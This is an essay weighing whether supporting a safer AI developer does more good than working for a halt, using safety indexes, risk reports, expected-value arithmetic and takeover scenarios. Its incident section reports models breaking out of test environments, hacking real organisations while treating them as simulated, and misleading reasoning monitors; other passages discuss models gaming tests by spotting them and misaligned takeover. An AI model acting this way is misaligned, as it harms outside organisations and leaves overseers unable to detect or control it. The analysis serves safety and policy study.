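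Policy influence may be the largest benefit. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. Over 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools for pacing AI. Governments might have paid less attention to Amodei if he had not been running a leading AI company. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. One user in the LessWrong exchange added that people who believe their own company has a double-digit chance of killing everyone should say so and ask the government to stop everybody, including them.

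A small influence on policy can outweigh a large change in who leads. In Gan's baseline, a binding rule on the pace of research raises the chance of success by 69 percentage points. Making such a rule three percentage points more likely therefore raises the chance of success by about 2 points, as much as making the careful developer 10 points more likely to lead. If the company's presence makes the rule three points less likely, the loss cancels the gain from that better chance of leading.

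## How large are the safety differences between leading developers today?

The imagined Anthropic employee thinks success is 15 percentage points likelier if Anthropic leads than if a rival does. That gap, G in the calculation of the net value of support, is a guess, because nobody has yet built AI capable enough to test it. People can refine it by studying how each company's current models behave, how the company organises its safety work and what it has given up for safety. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but there is very little on how many percentage points that care adds to the chance of success.

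### How the models behave in tests

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own misalignment tests on the other's public models, using simulated scenarios with some safeguards switched off. They tested for cooperation with misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), and neither company's models consistently did better. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's half of the exercise, rated it better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, mainly because they were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving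 detailed instructions for making drugs.

Anthropic had no obvious motive to overrate a competitor, so its verdict on o3 is fairly credible. But which company had the safer models in 2025 depended on which OpenAI model you looked at.

A larger comparison found the same kind of variation. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that its models and those from OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, as did models from the same company. The researchers wanted to find gaps and contradictions in the documents that specify how models should behave, not to rank developers, and a model that weighs two good principles differently from another isn't necessarily less safe. If a developer's care matters,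 its advantage should last across generations of models, which a single round of tests can't show.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It covered the AI agents these developers use internally. The main worry was "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. Rogue deployment is closer to alignment failure than a chatbot's willingness to explain how to make drugs, because developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public.

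### Models that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all failed in roughly the same way within about two months, when their models got into real computer systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

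Anthropic has published the most detail. In September it assessed four incidents, after finding another one from January. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

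The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but continued in most reruns.

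Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they had done. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

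Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches less thoroughly has less to disclose. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records but missed some records that should have been included. It found the fourth incident only in August, while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September, according to Last Week in AI (2026), but comparing that number with Anthropic's four doesn't show whose models are safer, because each company also decides what to report as an incident.

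Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement within a few months, but all three models come from the same developer, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has an advantage over other developers.

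Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI has a similar difficulty. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. A careful company's good intentions are worth less if it can't tell in advance which of its models will behave badly.

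### How the companies organise their safety work

Company practice is easier to compare, because outsiders can ask the same questions about every company. The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table shows five of the nine companies, scored from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

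| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
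| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Anthropic ranks first, but it leads OpenAI by only 0.38 of a grade point and xAI by about two points. The size of the safety gap therefore depends on which company would lead if Anthropic didn't, and it is much larger if that company is xAI than if it is OpenAI or Google.

Existential safety is the area most closely related to alignment success. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and control, and its technical safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+ in this area. Anthropic's advantage is larger in governance and information sharing, which may make a company more careful but don't by themselves align a model.

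The index also gives credit for measures that have little to do with alignment, such as watermarking AI-generated content and protecting users' privacy. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, and they are also the five highest-scoring companies. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more information that can earn credit. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.38 points is larger than the usual disagreement among the experts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

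Even so, the index probably reflects some real differences. The experts saw a gap between reassuring public statements and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They did not make the same complaint about Anthropic, though they criticised its military work. They also described the whole industry's efforts on existential safety as "entirely inadequate".

### Safety frameworks and promises to pause

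A safety framework is a company's published plan for recognising dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them. The experts found Anthropic's comparatively detailed, with commitments to outside audits, but wanted it to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the experts asked the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to misalignment and internal use, but it is unclear who could stop a deployment that its executives wanted. Meta has added detail about loss of control but needs a way to audit its compliance. xAI has set thresholds but has no procedure for deciding about deployment when a model crosses one. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no framework.

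The most important commitments were promises to stop. Anthropic included the one it had planned in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the third version of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) raises the concern that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

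A conditional promise keeps a company from handing the lead to someone worse, but it can't add much to the gap between developers. Suppose Careful will take six extra months for safety work only if Hasty does the same. If Hasty refuses, neither takes the time, and if Hasty agrees, both take it and become safer. Careful's promise may help bring about a joint slowdown, which could be very valuable, but it doesn't make Careful a safer leader than Hasty in either case. An unconditional promise would, because Careful would then take the time and Hasty would not.

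Vague thresholds also weaken the remaining commitments. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR had extensive access to private data. If a reviewer with that access can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company has a lot of discretion over any commitment that depends on it.

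### What the companies have given up

Choices that sacrifice profit are better evidence of a company's priorities than published plans, because a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to make them. In October 2026 Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, exchanged lists of Anthropic's conduct over the previous year, which Mowshowitz sets side by side. Amodei's list of sacrifices includes helping to pass a California AI safety law, strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a model release, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He also mentions Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, in which it lost a contract for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model.

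Calvin lists evidence on the other side, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and the abandoned commitment to pause. He also cites a letter to Congress attributing the hacking incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, but agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the comment better. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

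Many of the items on Amodei's list guard against misuse, not alignment failure. Refusing to help with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance does nothing directly to align a more capable model. Refusing is still some evidence of a leader's character, since leaders who give up money for one principle may do so for another. The items on Calvin's list about faster AI research are more directly relevant, because faster research leaves less time for alignment work.

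One sacrifice Anthropic made in 2026 directly concerned alignment. After the hacking incidents, it slowed some of its training to improve safety, but OpenAI did the same, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also added monitoring, isolated its test environments better and set stricter requirements for outside testers. These changes probably make its next models safer, but they widen the safety gap only if its rivals did less.

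### METR's review of the risk from misalignment

The most thorough published assessment of a developer's safety case concerns Anthropic's. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the chance of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It gave three reasons: the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, serious and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser forms of misalignment.

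Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

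The review was fairly light, since the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, so they were free to be critical.

If risk is low today because models have limited abilities, a review that finds low risk doesn't show whether one developer is safer than another. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if it has dangerous goals and can carry them out, and that today's models could do so one time in a thousand. If Careful's model has a 5% chance of having such goals, its risk is 0.005%. If Hasty's has a 25% chance, its risk is 0.025%. Both risks are low, and both would still be low if Hasty's chance were also 5%. But once models are capable enough to succeed nearly every time, Hasty's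 risk would be about 20 percentage points higher than Careful's if its chance of dangerous goals is 25%, and the same as Careful's if it is 5%.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critics in, and a company that had never faced such a review could easily look better. But Anthropic's openness has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason for secrecy if Anthropic is the safer developer, but the secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to check whether it is.

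Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the investigators' judgment. A fair comparison between developers would need this kind of evidence from each.

### From evidence to a difference in p

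Even a clear result in a developer's favour should change an estimate of the safety gap only to the extent that the test distinguishes safer developers from less safe ones. Suppose someone thinks Careful's lead is equally likely to add five percentage points to the chance of success or to add nothing, so they expect a gap of 2.5 points. Careful's models then do well in a test. If that result is twice as likely when the five-point gap is real as when there is no gap, the probability of a real gap rises to two thirds and the expected gap to 3.3 points. If the result is only 1.1 times as likely, the expected gap rises to 2.6 points.

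For tests of today's models, the lower figure may be closer to the truth. Cotra points out that it is hard to know whether a company's training has just taught its models to do well on alignment tests. A better score may reflect more practice rather than better goals. Models' abilities and tendencies can also change suddenly as they grow, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment.

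Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects to be watched, and METR (2026) warned in an earlier review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 that this could weaken the company's alignment results. A model may also behave worse because it believes that no real person can be hurt. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the models' 30% rate implies for the real world. If one company's models are better at spotting tests than another's, the difference in their scores may partly reflect that skill.

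The companies' own behaviour has a similar problem, because nobody has seen how any of them would act in the situation that matters most, when a leader might have strong but inconclusive signs that its newest model is dangerous, a competitor a few weeks behind, and hundreds of billions of dollars committed to computing power. Anthropic's delay to its next model in November is among the closest precedents, but investors welcomed it. The safety gap between developers may depend largely on what each would do if a delay threatened its lead.

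## When does backing a safer developer do more than trying to halt frontier development?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model can wait only until a rival catches up, whereas a halt would stop the rivals too. People who want to lower the chance of alignment failure can try to help a safer developer take the lead or try to halt all frontier development. Which does more depends partly on p, the probability of alignment success.

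### The arithmetic of a halt

Let s be the chance that things go well after a halt. For now, that includes both building very capable AI safely later and never building it at all. If an effort raises the probability of a halt by h, it raises the chance of a good outcome by

h × (s − p)

If s is 80% and p is 10%, each extra percentage point of probability that a halt happens adds 0.7 points. This gain falls steadily as p rises and reaches zero when p equals s. If p is higher than s, a halt does harm because it lowers the chance of success.

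Suppose the safer developer has 2.43 times the odds of success, as the imagined Anthropic employee estimates. Suppose also that s is 80%, and that the same money or work could either make that developer 10 percentage points more likely to lead or make a halt one point more likely. The last column shows how many points the effort would have to add to the chance of a halt to do as much good as backing the developer.

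| Success probability if a rival leads | Gain from backing the developer (points) | Gain from a 1-point rise in the chance of a halt (points) | Rise in the chance of a halt that would match the developer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.30 | 6.9 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.10 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.56 | −0.10 | none |

Backing the safer developer does more than working for a halt only when p is above about 6%. If the same effort could raise the chance of a halt by five percentage points instead of one, the break-even point would be about 36%.

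All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a given effort changes the probability of either outcome. The size of that change matters as much as p. Two people who both put p at 20% should choose differently if one thinks the effort raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point and the other thinks it raises it by five.

Working for a halt can be worthwhile even if a halt is unlikely, because h is the change in its probability. Suppose an effort multiplies the odds of either outcome by the same factor. Raising a developer's chance of leading from 30% to 40% multiplies its odds by 1.56, and the same factor would raise a 5% chance of a halt to 7.6%. The two efforts then break even when p is about 17%. The better choice also depends on a person's skills. An engineer who is good at training models may do little for a treaty, while one who understands chips could build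 the devices inspectors would need to enforce it.

The average value of p can mislead here too. Ana and Ben both put it at 50%, but Ana expects alignment to be moderately difficult, while Ben expects it to be either very easy or very hard. By Ana's estimate, backing the developer does seven times as much good as adding one percentage point to the chance of a halt. By Ben's estimate, backing the developer gains only 0.01 points, so if he also puts s at 80%, adding one point to the chance of a halt does 30 times as much good as backing the developer.

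### What the published strategies favour

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. They belong to a team at MIRI that considers extinction a likely result of the present course, so their p is low. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium if countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage, and high if either the US government races for dominance or private companies carry on with light regulation. They favour the halt but concede that it is hard to implement, delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Learning enough to resume safely could take decades.

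These ratings are judgements, and none of the four scenarios isolates the effect of having a more careful company in the lead. The light-regulation scenario comes closest, but Barnett and Scher don't expect it to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If governments take that control, a safer company may lose the power to decide how its models are used.

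Their more immediate aim is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development if governments decide to. This can appeal even to people who oppose a halt now. Suppose an optimist gives 90% probability to a world where alignment succeeds 95% of the time and 10% to one where it succeeds 5% of the time. Her p is 86%, so with s at 80%, an immediate halt would lower the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points. An off switch that governments used only in the bad world would raise it by 7.5 percentage points, provided they found out in time which world they were in.

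AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a managed slowdown called "Plan A". The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause new training runs in 2029 while inspectors locate the world's AI chips, then let research resume slowly and in the open. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts.

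The authors also describe what might happen without such a deal. In Plan C, a responsible leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and in Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports median estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, of the chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is.

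| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | 25% | 25–50% |
| C: the leader spends its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |

On Lifland's numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C (a responsible leader) adds 0.15 points to the chance of avoiding takeover, while moving it to Plan A (the deal) adds 0.47. Working for the deal is therefore better unless raising its probability is more than three times as hard as raising the probability of a responsible leader by the same amount.

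The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", but disagree about how likely it is to fail. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%.

Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's estimates show how much the choice between backing a safer developer and seeking a halt depends on p. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D and about 30% under Plan C, where a responsible company leads. Every author gives at least 70% under Plan A, which involves a treaty. By his estimates, the responsible company therefore adds about 20 percentage points and the treaty at least 60. Greenblatt gives 55% under Plan D and about 80% under Plan C, a gain of about 25 points. The treaty could add at most 26 points to his Plan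 D estimate, because no author goes above 81% for Plan A. An optimist may therefore expect a responsible company to achieve nearly everything a treaty could.

This comparison is rough because the figures come from different parts of the project and rest on slightly different assumptions. Greenblatt (2025) had earlier estimated a takeover risk of only 7% in his own version of Plan A, and with that figure the deal would add 38 points. The pattern still fits the logistic model fairly well. Going from Plan D to Plan C multiplies the odds of success by 3.9 in Kokotajlo's estimates and 3.3 in Greenblatt's, despite their very different starting points, and doubles them in Lifland's.

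*Against racing to AGI* also favours cooperation, but on grounds of national self-interest. Its first payoff table gives each of two countries 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and the paper then lowers the 2 to 1 to account for the extra danger. A country whose rival is certain to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, and the paper leaves open what that country should do. The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival, through offers to cooperate or threats that make racing unattractive.

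The paper also gives optimists about alignment a reason to support restraint. Only one of the five routes to catastrophe it describes is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others include people using an obedient system to seize power and a war to stop a rival from building such a system first. Someone who puts p at 95% could still want slower development because of these other dangers, which h × (s − p) leaves out.

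### How long would a halt last?

*AI 2040* also considers a full halt, which it calls Plan S. One co-author, replying to a critic in a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". *AI 2040* recommends Plan A because it predicts that a full halt would break down within a decade or so, and because alignment researchers would have learned less in the meantime without more capable models to study.

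Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, cites two nuclear agreements as precedents in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He adds that inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. The group calculates that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips. Each year, better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training easier to hide.

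Suppose s would be 80% if a halt held, but half of all halts collapse into the same race as before. For someone who puts p at 10%, s falls to 45%, so each percentage point added to the chance of a halt raises the chance of success by 0.35 points instead of 0.7. Working toward a halt may still be a good use of their effort. For someone who puts p at 70%, s falls to 75%, and the gain drops from 0.1 points to 0.05.

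The race after a collapse could also be worse than the one the halt interrupted. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns that companies might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go much faster. If that cut the success probability from 70% to 50% in the half of cases where the halt collapses, s would be 65% and the halt would do harm on average. This hardly matters to the pessimist, because s is still 42.5% if a collapse halves her 10% to 5%.

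Plan A is meant to limit this danger by having each country build its new data centres where the other can destroy them if the deal fails, and alignment research continues in the meantime. Lifland assumes a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. His estimated gain of 47 percentage points is therefore spread over about 12 doublings of effort, or slightly under four points per doubling, which doesn't require safety work to be unusually effective.

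Kokotajlo's group has also run about ten role-playing exercises that start with an agreement in principle on something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without opening up research and learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These exercises can show how a plan might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

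Many critics doubt that such a deal could happen. Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The authors largely share this doubt, since none of them gives the plan more than a 15% chance in their written estimates. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI progress.

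### Does a careful developer help or hinder a halt?

The two efforts can support each other. *Against racing to AGI* points out that tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals achieve little if nobody can stop development when a model fails them. A careful developer's tests are therefore worth more if governments can halt development, and its findings could persuade them to do so. Soares expects alignment work with modern methods to fail, but he sees some hope in this route. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that Plan A could produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut development down, though Soares thinks people are more likely to continue than to listen.

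In one of the role-playing exercises, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause. The players acting as the companies' chief executives told them to go faster.

A careful developer can also weaken the demand for a halt. One common objection to Plan A, according to Mowshowitz, is that people have warned of disaster and so far everything is fine. This objection sounds more convincing the better a company's models behave. But Kokotajlo mainly worries that a capable misaligned system would hide its goals. A company that fixes every visible fault might therefore remove the warning signs while the main danger remains.

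The last column of the first table shows roughly how large a drop in the chance of a halt a supporter can accept. At a p of 70%, backing the developer does more good than harm unless it makes a halt at least 15 percentage points less likely, and many people would put the chance of a halt below 15% to begin with. A drop of 1.6 points cancels the gain at a p of 10%, and a drop of 0.2 points cancels it at 1%. Pessimists about alignment therefore have good reason to consider how a company affects the politics of AI before they consider how safe its models are.

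The strategies conflict most directly over secrecy. Plan A would make companies publish how they train frontier models and would let dozens of firms in many countries catch up. A company following Plan C needs to guard the same knowledge, because its lead gives it time. If a state steals its model, the company loses that time, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that no AI company can yet prevent theft by a well-resourced government. Someone who backs a safer leader may therefore oppose the openness that a verified slowdown needs.

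National regulation is easier to combine with either approach. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several possible rules for American companies, including a temporary pause on improving frontier models and limits on which models may automate AI research. A careful company could support such rules without letting a domestic rival take the lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that regulating American companies would slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

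### What waiting costs

Even a halt that works perfectly delays whatever good an aligned AI would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assesses this delay by its effect on people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

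His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With x as the chance that AI kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI extended lives by only 20 years, to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

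These figures are a reason to doubt that never building very capable AI is as good as building it safely. In Bostrom's simplest model, a permanent halt gives people only about 3% of the life expectancy they would have after a success. Suppose s is 80%, with a 50% chance that people later build AI safely and a 30% chance that they never build it. If never building it is worth only 3% as much as building it safely, s is effectively about 51%, and anyone whose p is higher than that should oppose the halt.

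Far fewer people would die during a temporary halt. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, or 8% of those alive now. If success would have saved them all and failure kills everyone, a ten-year halt followed by an 80% chance of success saves about as many people as an immediate launch with a 74% chance. Counting the deaths during the delay therefore lowers the break-even p from 80% to 74%, which matters to optimists but changes little for someone who puts p at 20%.

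When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he finds that people should launch as soon as possible if the risk is low, and should usually wait a few years at most if it is higher. Very long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and safety work reduces it slowly. In his model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extreme and safety work barely reduces it.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of these calculations, but notes that if they count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The 620 million deaths would still be a terrible loss, but extinction would also prevent every later life, so the break-even p would move back towards 80%. His conclusions also depend on whose interests come first, because old and seriously ill people gain more from an early launch than healthy young people, who have more time to wait.

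In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system. The best pause often lasts a few months to a few years. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes the leading company is two to nine months ahead, so a careful company in that position could manage the shortest of these pauses alone. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year of extra time, and a company with that lead could wait that long only if its rivals waited too.

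## Do people's estimates of success explain their stance toward the labs?

If the logistic model captured everything that mattered, a person's estimate of the probability of success would largely determine their stance toward frontier developers. With the imagined Anthropic employee's figures, having the careful developer in the lead adds about 21 percentage points to the chance of success when p is 50%, but only 1.4 when p is 1% and 0.6 when p is 99%. People near 0% should see little difference between the developers and should oppose them all, since they have the most to gain from a halt. People in the middle should care a lot about who leads, though many of them will also have reason to want a halt. People near 100% should hardly care who leads, at least as far as alignment goes.

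Few people have published both an estimate and a stance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers it effectively zero. The table compares LeCun with three people discussed earlier.

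| Person | Estimate | Date | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Survival is so unlikely that doubling the chance leaves it at 0% | April 2022 | Wants a worldwide ban |
| Joe Carlsmith | A double-digit chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future | November 2025 | Joined Anthropic, but supports a suitable global prohibition |
| Holden Karnofsky | Roughly even odds that things go well if people stay reckless | July 2025 | Works at Anthropic, but would like AI progress to slow |
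| Yann LeCun | Effectively no chance of existential catastrophe | February 2025 | Favours openly released models |

All four roughly fit the prediction, but four well-known people are a poor test of it. Their reasons are more informative than their estimates, partly because the four define the risk differently. Karnofsky's "going well" excludes other bad outcomes besides alignment failure, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, which covers most of the curve.

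### Near-certain failure

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training leaves an AI system with drives that only loosely match what its developers rewarded. The mismatch makes a chatbot behave oddly. In a superintelligence, they argue, it would be fatal, because the system would use the world's resources to satisfy its drives and people would die as a side effect. Developers couldn't learn from the mistake because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares think care can't make up for the missing science, so it makes no difference whether Anthropic or a careless rival builds superintelligence first. They want a treaty that bans the work everywhere and restricts large collections of AI chips.

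Their pessimism is about AI built with anything like present methods. A forum user with similar views gave alignment a 70% chance if people could stop AI progress for 150 years and grow wiser in the meantime. By that estimate, for someone who puts p at 1%, each percentage point added to the chance of such a halt raises the chance of success by 0.69 points. This user would shut down both Anthropic and OpenAI today, and was not persuaded by the argument that people should support Anthropic because it is so much better.

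The other party to that exchange thought alignment research justified the extra capabilities work that comes with it. They wrote that it was very unlikely that humanity would survive if the world spent $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment, but die if it spent $210 billion and $1 billion. This argument is persuasive if people survive by solving alignment, because alignment spending rises tenfold while capabilities spending rises only 5%. The pessimist replied that the argument assumes people survive that way. If they are more likely to survive by stopping in time, the extra $10 billion brings the danger closer and the alignment money does little to help. The two disagree about how humanity might survive, and their disagreement has little to do with Anthropic's conduct.

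Another forum user denied that there is any gap between the leading labs, because they considered all frontier models about equally unaligned. Developers train a model to play a character, such as Claude, and hope that the character's good values will govern whatever the system does. The user doubted that these characters would be in charge of far more capable systems, and thought every lab would fail if they weren't. If they were, Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans could succeed, but Google DeepMind could probably work out in time how to do the same.

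This goes further than the logistic curve. Here the gap is zero whether current methods fail or work, so it stays at zero however a person divides their belief between those two cases. Even someone who put p at 50% would have no reason to prefer a careful lab.

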